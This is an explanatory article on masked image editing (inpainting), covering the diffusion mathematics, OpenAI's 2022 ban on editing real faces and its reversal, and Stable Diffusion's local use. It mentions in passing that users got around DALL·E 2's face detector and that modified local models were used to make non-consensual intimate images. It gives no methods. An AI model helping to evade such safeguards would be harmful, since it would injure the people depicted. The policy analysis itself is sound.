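# Content restrictions and user control in AI image editing: why hosted generators limit inpainting and local models do not

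## How masked editing works, and what changes when a company runs the model

In inpainting, a person marks part of a picture and a generative AI model redraws that part to fit the rest. The mark is called a mask, and it shows which pixels may change. People use inpainting to restore damaged photographs, remove objects from a scene, add new ones, and repair the hands and faces that image generators get wrong. Some people work on their own computers with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Others use an app, a website or a programming interface to reach hosted models, which run on a company's servers.

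Some hosted models allow inpainting, despite the common complaint that only local ones do. Stability AI is one of the companies behind the Stable Diffusion image models, and its customer guide, *inpainting via api or brand studio*, describes a hosted tool that accepts a mask, generates new content only inside it and leaves the rest intact. The software enforces an exact mask like this one, so pixels outside it should come back unchanged. Some other hosted tools accept only a guidance mask, which the model uses as a hint while it redraws the whole picture. Companies also filter requests and limit how many each user can make. Knowing what a mask does inside the model helps to show which of these limits come from fear of misuse.

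### One lamp, step by step

Suppose someone has a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of a living room and wants to replace the lamp on the side table. They paint over the lamp with a brush tool, type "a brass reading lamp" and wait a few seconds.

The model behind such a tool is typically a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise. To train one, developers take a large collection of images and add random noise to each in many small steps, until only static remains. A formula gives the image at any step t directly:

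noisy(t) = √ᾱ(t) · image + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ(t) is a number that shrinks from 1 for the clean image towards 0 for static. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network until the squared error of that prediction is small. To generate an image, the software runs the steps in reverse, starting from static and repeatedly removing a little of the predicted noise, twenty times in some systems and 250 in others. The network also receives the prompt at every step, which is why the static turns into a brass lamp and not a vase.

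Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed that a diffusion model can inpaint with no extra training. At every step the software makes two versions of the picture and joins them along the mask:

x(t−1) = m · known(t−1) + (1 − m) · generated(t−1)

The value of m is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to redraw. On the sofa and the wall, where m is 1, the software uses the original photograph with noise added to match the current step. On the lamp, where m is 0, it uses the model's output. The model is not changed. Each backward step depends only on the current picture, so the software can overwrite part of the picture at any step, provided the noise there has the right strength.

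At the last step, ᾱ is 1, so no noise remains and every pixel of the sofa and the wall matches the original. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) still applies this rule to data from a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles, where the gap to fill is a dead region of the detector.

Masked editing is most likely to fail where the known and generated parts of the picture join. When Lugmayr and colleagues used the bare rule on a picture of a dog, the model filled the gap with fur that had the right texture but made no sense as part of the animal. They attribute this to the software drawing the noisy known pixels without regard to what the model has just generated beside them. Every step therefore introduces a new mismatch, and the later steps make changes too small to repair it. Their remedy is to add one step's worth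 of noise to the whole picture after each join and denoise it again, which gives the model another chance to make the parts match. The benefit levelled off at about ten repeats, and each repeat takes more computing time. In the living-room example, this can help the model produce a lamp that stands on the table instead of a brass-coloured shape that stops at the edge of the mask.

### The mask on a 64 × 64 grid

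RePaint works directly on pixels, which is slow. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open-weight image models, works on a compressed version of the image instead. Rombach and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) because training a strong pixel model often took hundreds of GPU days. An encoder turns the picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent. The noising and denoising happen on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey, describes the same arrangement for medical images.

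The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and stores four numbers in each cell of the resulting grid, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*, which two of the model's developers wrote. The 512 × 512 photograph becomes a 64 × 64 grid, so 786,432 colour values are reduced to 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. This reduction is much of the reason the model is practical on a home computer, but it also causes problems for masks.

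A marked square of 100 × 100 pixels covers 12.5 × 12.5 cells, because each cell is eight pixels wide. If its top left corner lines up with the grid, the square contains 144 whole cells and cuts through another 25 along its right and bottom edges. Most of those 25 are half lamp and half wallpaper, but a yes-or-no mask on the grid has to treat each cell as entirely marked or entirely unmarked. If the software counts them as marked, the model also redraws a strip of wallpaper four pixels wide outside the marked area. If it counts them as unmarked, a strip of the old lamp remains.

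*Blended Latent Diffusion* (Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski, 2022) applies the masking rule to this grid. The software shrinks the mask eightfold and, at every step, blends the model's latent with a latent of the original noised to the same level. This method has two further problems. First, encoding loses information, so even an unedited picture often looks visibly different after passing through the encoder and decoder. Few people would notice the change on wallpaper, but they do notice it on a face or a line of print. If a family portrait hangs behind the lamp, the faces in it may shift slightly even though they lie outside the area being edited. Second, a thin mask, such as one a few pixels wide for the lamp's cord, can nearly disappear on the coarse grid, leaving the edit with little or no effect. Avrahami and colleagues therefore start with a thickened mask and narrow it during denoising.

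To make the mask exact, the software has to paste the original pixels back after decoding:

final = m · original + (1 − m) · edited

This applies the same masking rule once, to two finished pictures, so everything outside the mask exactly matches the original. It also leaves a seam, because the decoder's small changes in colour and texture stop abruptly at the mask's edge. Avrahami and colleagues tried several ways to avoid this on a portrait, using a prompt that asked for red hair. Plain pasting left noticeable seams, a standard retouching method called Poisson blending changed the hair colour, and adjusting the latent made the result too smooth. Tuning the system's weights separately for each picture gave the best results, but that is a lot of work for a small edit.

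### Models trained to inpaint

Developers can also build the mask into the model. To make the Stable Diffusion inpainting model, they added five input channels to an existing network, which gave it five more numbers for every cell of the grid. Four of these channels hold the compressed photograph with the marked area blanked out, and the fifth holds the mask. The developers set the new connections to zero so that the extra inputs had no influence at first. They then trained the network for 440,000 steps on images with artificial masks, a quarter of which covered the entire image. A network with these inputs can use the room around the gap at every step to make the fill match, whereas under the masking rule the software restores the room after the model has produced its output.

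A model built for inpainting tends to preserve the unmasked area less well than an ordinary one. Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide to the company's free software for running such models, compares the two. An ordinary Stable Diffusion model mostly preserves what lies outside the mask but leaves the mask's outline visible. The inpainting model makes a cleaner picture with a more natural transition, and for that reason is more likely to change the unmasked area. The two differ little on simple jobs, such as erasing rocks from a road.

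The same guide covers several ways to control this trade-off. A user can blur the edge of the mask to soften the join, or paste the original pixels back, which makes the join look less natural. Another option cuts out the area around the mask, enlarges it, edits the enlargement and lays it back over the photograph. With a margin of 32 pixels, the lamp's cut-out is 164 pixels wide. Enlarging it to 512 makes the marked square span about 39 cells instead of 12.5. The edge cells remain, but each covers a much thinner strip of the room.

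### Editing by instruction

In instruction-based editing, the user writes an instruction such as "replace the lamp with a brass one" instead of drawing a mask. The model uses the photograph and the instruction to generate a complete new picture, including parts the user didn't ask to change, such as the sofa and wall.

Researchers can measure how well an edit preserves the rest of an image. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-Image-Edit, an open-weight editor from Alibaba, on 1,053 edits from a public test set with a hand-drawn mask for each edit. The model received only the written instructions, and the researchers then compared the areas outside the masks with the originals. The match was 12.1 decibels, on a scale where higher means closer, which corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the range from black to white. This figure exaggerates the visible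 difference, because a slight shift in framing misaligns every pixel. The size of the test images also lowered the score. On a subset of 160 edits, the match rose from 12.2 to 22.3 decibels when the images were 1,024 pixels wide, the size that suits the editor best. When the researchers fed results back in for further rounds of refinement, the match on the full set fell to 9.9 decibels.

*Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counted how many pixels outside the edited area stayed unchanged, meaning that their red, green and blue values, each on a scale of 0 to 255, moved by less than 20 in total. By that fairly generous standard, FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight editor from the German company Black Forest Labs, left about 57% of these pixels unchanged on each of two benchmarks. Qwen-Image-Edit left 57% unchanged on one and 48% on the other. The count excludes edits meant to alter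 the whole picture, such as a change of style.

Their results on training are more telling for the question of why products behave as they do. An earlier training method, which scored each edited picture as a whole, made both models better at following instructions and cut the share of unchanged pixels by 6 to 11 percentage points. The method that Xu and colleagues propose scores the edited area and the rest separately, and it raised the share by 3 to 6 points. So a developer who tunes an editor for pleasing overall results can make it worse at leaving things alone without meaning to restrict anybody. The collateral changes can reach people, too. *Rethinking Where to Edit*, *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026)

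 gives an example in which Qwen-Image-Edit altered a woman's appearance although the instruction had nothing to do with her.

A company can still offer an exact mask on top of a model that redraws the whole picture, but it is hard to make the result look right. Jiang and colleagues took the same Qwen outputs and pasted the original pixels back outside the hand-drawn masks. The surroundings became identical to the source, and average similarity to the reference edits rose from 0.67 to 0.85, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. (The unedited photographs score 0.87, so a high score can reflect leaving the picture alone as much as editing it well.) Pasting the pixels back is easy, but an automatic check for visible seams rejected every composite that the researchers' system had accepted.

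### What the mask is worth to the user

A user's mask shows where to make the edit, which the written instruction does not fully specify. Software can try to infer the location from the instruction, but it does so poorly. Jiang and colleagues had two standard recognition models draw masks from the instructions, and the overlap with the human masks averaged 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 48% of 90 edits with a face or text near the edited area, pasting through the automatic masks changed a face or text that should have stayed the same. Extra checks reduced this to 2%, but they also resulted in no edit in about a third of cases.

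A precise mask can miss the shadow of the object being replaced. If a user replaces a lamp and masks the old one tightly, the old lamp's shadow stays on the wall, even though the new lamp should cast a different one. Jiang and colleagues leave a narrow margin around the mask for shadows and reflections. An instruction-based model can redraw the shadow along with everything else, and the user needs no skill with a brush.

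Local use also makes an edit repeatable. The software derives its random noise from a number called the seed. A user who keeps the same seed, model file, settings and prompt will get essentially the same result again, and can change one word of the prompt to see its effect. A hosted service can offer some of this, but the customer depends on the company to keep the old model available. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises developers moving to its newer models to compare how well each preserves identity, check for unwanted changes, and repeat requests to measure consistency.

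Preserving the rest of a photo matters most when it shows people. If someone edits a photo of a living room using an exact mask, the pixels showing a grandmother on the sofa, outside the mask, don't change. A full redraw generates a new likeness of her, which is usually good, but her family will be the first to notice if it isn't.

### The same model on two computers

The same model can be hosted or run locally. On its *stable diffusion inpainting* page, Replicate sells runs of a Stable Diffusion inpainting model for about $0.0029 each and also tells visitors that they can run it on their own computer. The edited image could be the same either way, but a hosted run also involves the company running the model.

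A hosted service receives the photograph, mask and prompt, and generates the result on its own servers. The company can therefore filter both what goes into the model and what comes out before the customer receives it. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images. When it blocks a request, the error message can include the stage at which the block occurred, input or output, and a broad category such as "sexual" or "harassment". Developers can choose between standard and less restrictive filtering, but the guide lists no setting that turns filtering off.

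When the model runs locally, the photograph never leaves the user's computer, though a filter may still be present. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists a safety checker as part of its Stable Diffusion inpainting software. This classifier estimates whether a generated image could be considered offensive or harmful, but it runs on the user's own computer, and no company learns what it finds. Developers can also keep certain material out of the training data. The model card for Stable Diffusion's first version acknowledges that the training set contained adult material and was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations", which implies that a company hosting the model should add safeguards.

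A company can see the image and prompt in a request, but it can't tell from them whether the person pictured has consented to the edit. A photograph of someone at the beach is the same file whether that person or a stranger uploads it. A company that judges by image and prompt alone must treat both uploads alike, so it will either stop some people from editing photos of themselves or let strangers edit those photos too.

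Hosting also lets the company control who can use the model. Stability AI requires an account or subscription and an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify itself before it can use the image models. A company that issues a key can also withdraw it, whereas someone running a model locally has no account that can be closed. A website that distributes a model can remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

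Legal exposure also changes when a company runs the model. If someone uses a hosted service to make a harmful image of a real person, the victim could try to sue the user or the company whose servers produced it. Whether a claim against the company succeeds depends on local law, but the company can be found, has money, and may have records that identify the user. With a local model, the obvious defendant is the user, who is often unknown. The developer is less directly involved and has published a licence and a list of misuses, but nobody monitors whether local users follow these terms. The Stable Diffusion model card lists impersonating people without their consent as a misuse. Its entry on sexual content refers to the consent of "the people who might see it", not the people in the picture.

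### Five possible explanations

Eight cases between 2022 and December 2026 are relevant to why hosted editing is limited. The five possible explanations lead to different predictions.

If misuse policy explains the limits, they should depend on the content of the edit. The tool would allow an edit to a lamp but refuse one to a stranger's photograph, whatever kind of mask it accepts.

If model design is the cause, edits to the lamp should go wrong as much as edits to the portrait. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI's customers complained on its developer forum under titles such as *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*. In another thread, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, the company's support staff called the behaviour a known limitation of that model, acknowledged that the older DALL·E 2 handled masks as expected,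 and mentioned plans for precise inpainting. Their reply suggests a technical shortcoming rather than a rule. But model design alone cannot explain why a company leaves its customers to paste the original pixels back themselves, since that step is so easy.

A company might leave masks out to keep its product simple. A text box suits more people than a brush and sliders, and the company may judge that most customers would rather not see a mask. If that is the reason, the consumer app would probably lack masks, while the version for professionals or developers would include them.

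Business pressure includes computing costs and the demands of advertisers, payment firms and app stores. Limits that result from it should vary with the price plan or appear soon after bad publicity, rather than after new findings about harm. Limits that result from law should be the easiest to identify, since they should differ between countries and begin when a statute takes effect, although a cautious company may well act earlier.

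The explanations also overlap. A company can present a limit it adopted for fear of a lawsuit as a safety policy, and a company that would rather not offer precise edits of real people has little reason to hurry to improve a model that does them badly.

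## DALL·E 2's ban on editing real faces and its reversal in 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, a hosted model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It could inpaint from the start. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *What Do WALL-E and Salvador Dalí Have in Common*, OpenAI's Alex Nichol demonstrated this on a picture of a teddy bear playing a trumpet underwater. Nichol erased the trumpet and typed a short command, and the model put a guitar in its place.

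Few people could try DALL·E 2 at launch. Before then, OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and they advised the company to begin with trusted users only. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that about 400 people had access, including OpenAI staff. Over the next six months, the company let in more than a million others, and it first tightened and then relaxed its rules on photographs of real people.

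### The ban of June 2022

At first OpenAI relied mostly on its testers' restraint. In May, Jang (2022) explained in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. In June, OpenAI emailed testers new rules, which Vice quoted in *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. Testers could now share realistic faces of people who did not exist, because OpenAI had added two safeguards against "deceptive content". The system would reject attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, not just political figures as before, and it would block uploads of human faces.

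The upload ban came two months after the launch. Some testers had already edited photographs of people and then lost the ability, which explains why OpenAI later wrote of users who "miss" it.

OpenAI kept the ban when it began inviting a million people from its waiting list on 20 July. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company again said it rejected uploads with realistic faces to prevent deceptive content. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the broadcaster KQED that the rule was an effort to combat misinformation and disinformation about people (*'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*). Other rules had a similar aim. Michigan Public (2022) reported that OpenAI prohibited pictures of ballot boxes and protests. That rule would also have stopped a teacher from using DALL·E to illustrate a lesson on voting.

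Sexual images of real people were a separate concern, and OpenAI had other defences against them. It had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and its filters blocked adult content whether or not it showed a real person. The face ban added another barrier by preventing users from uploading a photograph of a real person, such as a neighbour, to edit.

Little published evidence suggests that abuse had become common before the ban. Jang reported in May that users had made over 3 million images, and that OpenAI's checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) converted this into about 450 violations in three million images. That is the most that reviewers could have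 confirmed, because the 0.05% applied only to images that users downloaded or shared. It also excludes violations that the checks missed. The testers were a small, vetted group who knew that OpenAI was watching, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what a million strangers would do.

The ban fairly clearly came from misuse policy rather than from how the model works. DALL·E 2 could replace a trumpet, and it could have replaced the curtains behind a family just as well. OpenAI refused the family's photograph because it showed real faces, even if the mask covered only the curtains.

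### The email of 19 September

At the end of August, while the ban was still in force, OpenAI added outpainting to the editor. This feature extends a picture beyond its original borders and continues its shadows, reflections and textures. (Boing Boing's *DALL·E's new outpainting feature extends images* (2022) covered the launch on 31 August, although OpenAI's timeline later listed it under July.) Users still could not upload photographs with realistic faces in them.

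On 19 September OpenAI emailed users that they could upload and edit photographs with faces. Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces the message. People had told the company that they missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to help patients visualise results, and film-makers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI wrote that it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, had worked to reduce "false flags", and had built "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse".

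OpenAI did not say in the email how much the filters had improved or how the new techniques worked.

The first results were harmless enough, with users posting pictures of themselves as wrestlers, samurai and, in one example from Gizmodo (2022), a dungeon master. Nine days after the email, OpenAI dropped the waiting list. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

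### Banning faces or judging requests

Under the ban, the software only had to detect whether an upload contained a realistic face. Computers can do this fairly easily, without judging the user's intent, and the rule was simple to explain. But it treated a surgeon and a harasser alike, and it blocked a large share of ordinary editing because most photographs that people care about have someone in them.

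A ban on faces also lets some harmful pictures through. Creative Bloq reported that some users had found ways around the detector. Friends or colleagues can recognise a person from a tattoo, a uniform or a front garden. A picture can also deceive without showing a real person. The Decoder gave the example of invented children in a war zone, which could mislead the public as badly as a fake photograph of a celebrity.

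After 19 September 2022, OpenAI allowed users to edit images of real faces and screened the rest of the request instead. It used filters to check the prompt and the uploaded image, and automated and human monitoring to detect misuse that the filters missed. This allows harmless edits, such as changing the curtains in a family photo, but it requires much harder judgements than detecting a face. The software has to recognise many kinds of sexual, political and violent content, and it will block some harmless edits and allow some harmful ones.

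The people such filters wrongly block differ from those the ban blocked, though the groups can overlap. A violence filter could reject a photograph of a patient's wounds before facial reconstruction, or a film-maker's fight scene, so two of the groups that OpenAI named in its email may have gained less than the person trying on a hairstyle. Customers had already complained that the filters were overzealous and somewhat inaccurate, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2*.

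In Jang's figures from May, the checks flagged 0.05% of images, and reviewers confirmed 30% of those flags. At the same rates, the 2 million images that users made each day in September would have produced 1,000 flags a day, about 700 of them on images that broke no rule. The real number could have been far from this, since both the filters and the users had changed, but the estimate shows why a company with millions of images to check cares about false flags as well as missed abuse.

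Content filters are weakest against a picture that is harmful only because it is false or unwanted. For example, someone could edit a photograph of a colleague to show them in a bar on a day they had called in sick. The edited picture would contain nothing sexual, political or violent. The ban would have blocked this edit at upload if the detector found the face. After the ban was lifted in September 2022, the main obstacle was a rule about consent.

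Because DALL·E 2 used masks, OpenAI could in principle have accepted photographs of people and refused only edits whose mask touched a face. This rule would have let a family change the curtains in its photograph, though it might have blocked a change of hairstyle. It would also have allowed edits that put a person in a false or humiliating setting without changing their face, such as adding a bar behind a colleague. It would not have prevented nudification either, since that alters the body and leaves the face recognisable.

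### Consent that nobody could check

OpenAI reminded users in its email that its policy "still" barred them from uploading images of anyone without that person's consent. The rule had mattered little during the ban, because the software rejected most photographs of recognisable people. After the ban ended, it was the only rule that directly concerned the wishes of the person pictured.

PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) said it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce the rule, and Creative Bloq wrote that enforcement did not seem practically possible.

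The uses that OpenAI listed show why consent is hard to verify. A person trying on a hairstyle is both the user and the subject, so consent is not a problem if the photograph really is a selfie. A company could check that by comparing the photograph with a live picture from the user's camera, but it would have to collect biometric data from everyone who wants to try on a hairstyle. The same check would block a surgeon from editing a patient's photograph, because their faces wouldn't match. The patient's consent, if there is any, is in a hospital file, and an actor's is in a contract that may not cover AI editing. Family photos usually have no record of consent, and some of the people in them may be small children.

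Even with a signed consent form, the company would still have to verify that the signature was real and belonged to the person pictured. It would also have to know which edits that person had agreed to, since someone may accept a new background but not a new outfit.

Even when nobody checks a consent declaration, honest users learn from it what the company expects, and the company can cite it to close an account when somebody complains. But the complaint has to come from the person in the picture, who may never see the picture. If they do, they must work out which generator made it before they know where to complain. Hosted tools that depend on a consent declaration therefore protect people mainly after the harm is done, and only if they find out about it.

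### Did Stable Diffusion force the change?

Many users at the time did not believe OpenAI's account. Stability AI had openly released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, four weeks before the email, and anyone running it on their own computer could edit any face they liked. One Slashdot commenter doubted that OpenAI would have changed its mind without a rival that had no such restriction. Creative Bloq called competitors' less cautious approach "probably another big influence".

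Those are guesses from timing, but there is some better evidence that competition affected OpenAI's decisions. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers had been excited to get DALL·E 2 out because "others were catching up", months before Stable Diffusion appeared. From July, OpenAI also charged for edits once a user's free credits ran out, at $15 for 115 credits, or about 13 cents an edit. After Stable Diffusion's release, customers whose edits OpenAI refused could use that instead.

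More evidence came out in 2026, when a court unsealed documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They include text messages from 2022, published in Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, worried that the company's open-source efforts did not go far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible but objected to rushing out a release in a couple of weeks because of a rumour about Stability. On 1 October 2022, twelve days after the email on faces, chief executive Sam Altman told the board he wanted to release a language model that could run on home computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

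These messages are strong evidence that the leaders were thinking about Stability. However, they concern open-source releases and language models, and none mentions uploads of faces.

There are also reasons to doubt that competition was the whole cause. OpenAI had been widening access since May, before it had an open rival of similar quality. Competition could also have given OpenAI a commercial reason to stay strict, to set itself apart from Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel described OpenAI as having positioned itself as the more brand-friendly choice, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) noted that people were already using Stable Diffusion to make nude images of celebrities.

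Stable Diffusion may also have mattered by reducing what the ban could achieve. Hany Farid, an expert on faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that his group needed about an hour to get the open model running, and that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore". Casper, Christoffersen and Yew reached a similar view in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content out of DALL·E 2, and credited its safeguards, but argued that these did little for victims once others had copied the model without them. If OpenAI's staff reasoned like this, they would have concluded that the ban still kept their own product from causing harm, but that it protected the public less while restricting legitimate users as much as before.

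OpenAI probably lifted the ban because users asked for the feature, its filters had improved to some unknown degree, and competition from a rival gave it more to lose by refusing. Only the first reason has much direct support, and that support comes from user requests that OpenAI itself selected and quoted.

### DALL·E 3 and its editor

OpenAI's next image model, DALL·E 3, launched without an editor like DALL·E 2's. The *DALL·E 3 system card* (October 2023) describes a system that generates a new image from a text prompt. A footnote in the full version contrasts DALL·E 3's approach, control through detailed prompts, with "editing the image directly". A user who disliked the lamp in a picture would ask for another picture with a different lamp.

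The footnote is about how people steer the model and doesn't mention misuse. That fits the idea that OpenAI was simplifying its product, since many customers used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, where people naturally type another request. The footnote doesn't rule out that OpenAI was also cautious about photographs of real people, which a tool without uploads avoids.

ChatGPT gained a selection editor in April 2024, about six months after the system card. Kundu's *ChatGPT now lets you edit AI images created in DALL-E on* presented the editor as useful and convenient because users could add, remove or touch up parts of a picture without leaving the chat. It worked only on images that DALL·E had generated, so users could not edit their own family photos with it, which DALL·E 2 had allowed since September 2022.

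## Stable Diffusion and masked editing on the user's own computer

While OpenAI was still blocking photographs of real faces, Stability AI released a model to the public that could edit them. In mid-August 2022 it shared Stable Diffusion with just over a thousand researchers, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL·E 2's filters against pictures of public figures. On 22 August the company let everybody download it, and the software developer Willison (2022) wrote a week later that "they released the whole thing".

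The download contained the trained weights and came with code, a licence and an image filter. In a statement to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) said it released models openly "to promote access for all" and to let developers adapt them. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer could provide. The masking rule works on a diffusion model without retraining, so anyone with the weights and some programming skill could build an inpainting tool. People soon built such tools and released them for free.

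### Repairing a wedding photograph

Suppose a woman has scanned her grandparents' wedding photograph. The bride is undamaged, but water has stained the groom's jacket, a rip has removed his left eye, and the corner that showed part of the church door is missing.

She first masks the three damaged areas and tells the software to paste the original pixels back everywhere else. This keeps the bride's face exactly as scanned, which a full redraw could not guarantee.

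For the jacket, she adjusts the strength, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise the software adds to the marked area before the model redraws it. At a strength of 0.5 and a setting of 50 steps, the software adds noise up to the halfway point and runs only the last 25 steps. With the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion's first versions, the starting grid is about 0.53 times the compressed photograph plus 0.85 times random noise. The lapel and larger folds still show through, so the model keeps them and redraws the cloth. If the stain also shows through, she raises the strength and tries again. The missing corner has no detail to keep, so she sets the strength to 1 and the model starts from random noise.

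The eye is harder to restore because Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on pictures of her grandfather, so it would generate a believable eye that isn't his. But she has other pictures of him from those years, and DreamBooth, a method that appeared in 2022, can teach a model a particular subject from three to five images. She can train her own copy of the model on his face and use it to fill the gap. The new eye is still invented, but it is a better guess at what his looked like.

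She generates thirty versions of the church door and notes the seed of the best one. If a cousin later finds another print with a darker door, she can reuse that seed, change one word of the prompt and keep most of the stonework. No company sees the photograph. That may matter little for a 1950s wedding, but a designer revising a picture of an unreleased product may have signed an agreement not to show it to anyone.

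This kind of control can also help designers get copyright protection. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) explains that the office will not register an image made by AI alone, because it has no human author, but may protect a person's arrangement of AI-generated material. In February 2025 the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture by Kent Keirsey, head of the image software company Invoke. *A Landmark Ruling* (Ogden, 2025) reports that Keirsey made about 35 inpainting edits and documented each decision. Invoke based its case on his choices of where to inpaint and which results to keep. The registration was also good advertising for Invoke, which sells inpainting tools, but it shows that a record of masked edits can help someone claim copyright in the result.

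Learning to do all this takes an evening or two, and it requires a suitable graphics card. A hosted editor might remove the stain in response to one sentence, so local control is worth the trouble mainly when the user cares about the details or when a hosted service refuses to edit the picture.

### A licence and a filter in the user's hands

Stability AI released the model under the Creative ML OpenRAIL-M licence. Licences of this family allow free use and redistribution but forbid certain uses, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. Stability AI's licence for a later version, for example, bans using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the terms.

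Stability AI cannot see what people do on their own computers, so it may not know when someone breaks these terms. If it did find out and sue, it might lose. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that such a licence depends on copyright in the thing licensed, and that a model's weights may not qualify for copyright because a computer produced them through training. The terms might still count as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley found no case of a model maker suing people who used Stable Diffusion for intimate images, although they thought such users would make perfect test cases. They also cite a civil suit brought by San Francisco's city attorney.

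The people who proposed such licences had seen part of the difficulty in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020).

They acknowledged that terms may be hard to enforce, for example when a large corporation breaks the terms set by a developer with little money. With Stable Diffusion, by contrast, the developer was a company that would have had to pursue private individuals it could not identify.

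The filter was a classifier that checked finished images against a fixed list of sexual concepts. Stability AI included it by default, said that users could readily adjust it, and described its purpose as removing outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". This filter is useful to a teacher who wants to avoid showing a class an unexpected sexual image. It does little to protect the person in an edited photograph, because whoever wants the image runs the filter on their own computer and can choose not to use it.

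### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion compared

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025, since revised), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue that such choices by companies shaped the abuse that followed. They begin with the two image models of 2022.

Researchers later got some sexual content past DALL·E 2's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 did become effective tools for making such images. Stability AI had tested the original model with users before release, but published no account of anyone testing it for this risk.

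A model fills a gap with the kinds of things it has seen, so its training data matters. Stability AI's first models learnt from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included a substantial amount of pornography. It also contained illegal material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers in 2023 discovered hundreds of child sexual abuse images in an open dataset that developers had used for Stable Diffusion and other popular models. A model trained without sexual images can still learn to make them, but someone has to collect the images and train it further.

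At first, abusers mostly targeted celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the spread to other people largely to tools programmers built around the model in the following months. DreamBooth let the model learn a person's likeness from a handful of pictures instead of the thousands that exist of a film star. Inpainting let people turn an ordinary photograph of someone, such as a yearbook portrait or a holiday picture on social media, into a sexual one. The woman repairing her grandfather's eye in a photograph relies on the same two techniques, so a developer can't simply leave them out.

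Later evidence fits this account, with some gaps. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual fakes from an anonymous message board over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that increase comes from the choice of source, since one of the main earlier studies covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. Detection software attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family. Another 2,363 images were real photographs in which only part, such as the clothing, had been changed. These are the closest match to inpainting, but the software often misclassified them as unedited, so the researchers did not try to identify the models used, and the study does not show how many came from local inpainting.

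### What two models can prove

The comparison does show that a capable image model need not lead to large-scale abuse of this kind, because OpenAI ran one for over a million people and no such pattern became known.

Comparing OpenAI's model with Stability AI's downloadable one can't establish which of OpenAI's choices made the difference, because the two models differed on all of them. OpenAI withheld the weights, cleaned the training data, screened requests, knew who its customers were and, for part of 2022, refused photographs of faces.

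The evidence is also uneven, because people who modify Stable Diffusion often publish the results, where researchers can count them, while only OpenAI can search its own records. Tools for making clothed people appear undressed had been spreading since about 2017, so some of the later growth in this abuse might have happened anyway, or with another company's open model.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing how much risk open models add beyond existing tools. The paper applies this test to a 2023 study of fake intimate images by the research company Graphika. It accepts Graphika's evidence that open models drove the growth of services that make these images, but notes that the study did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

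### Three versions from one company

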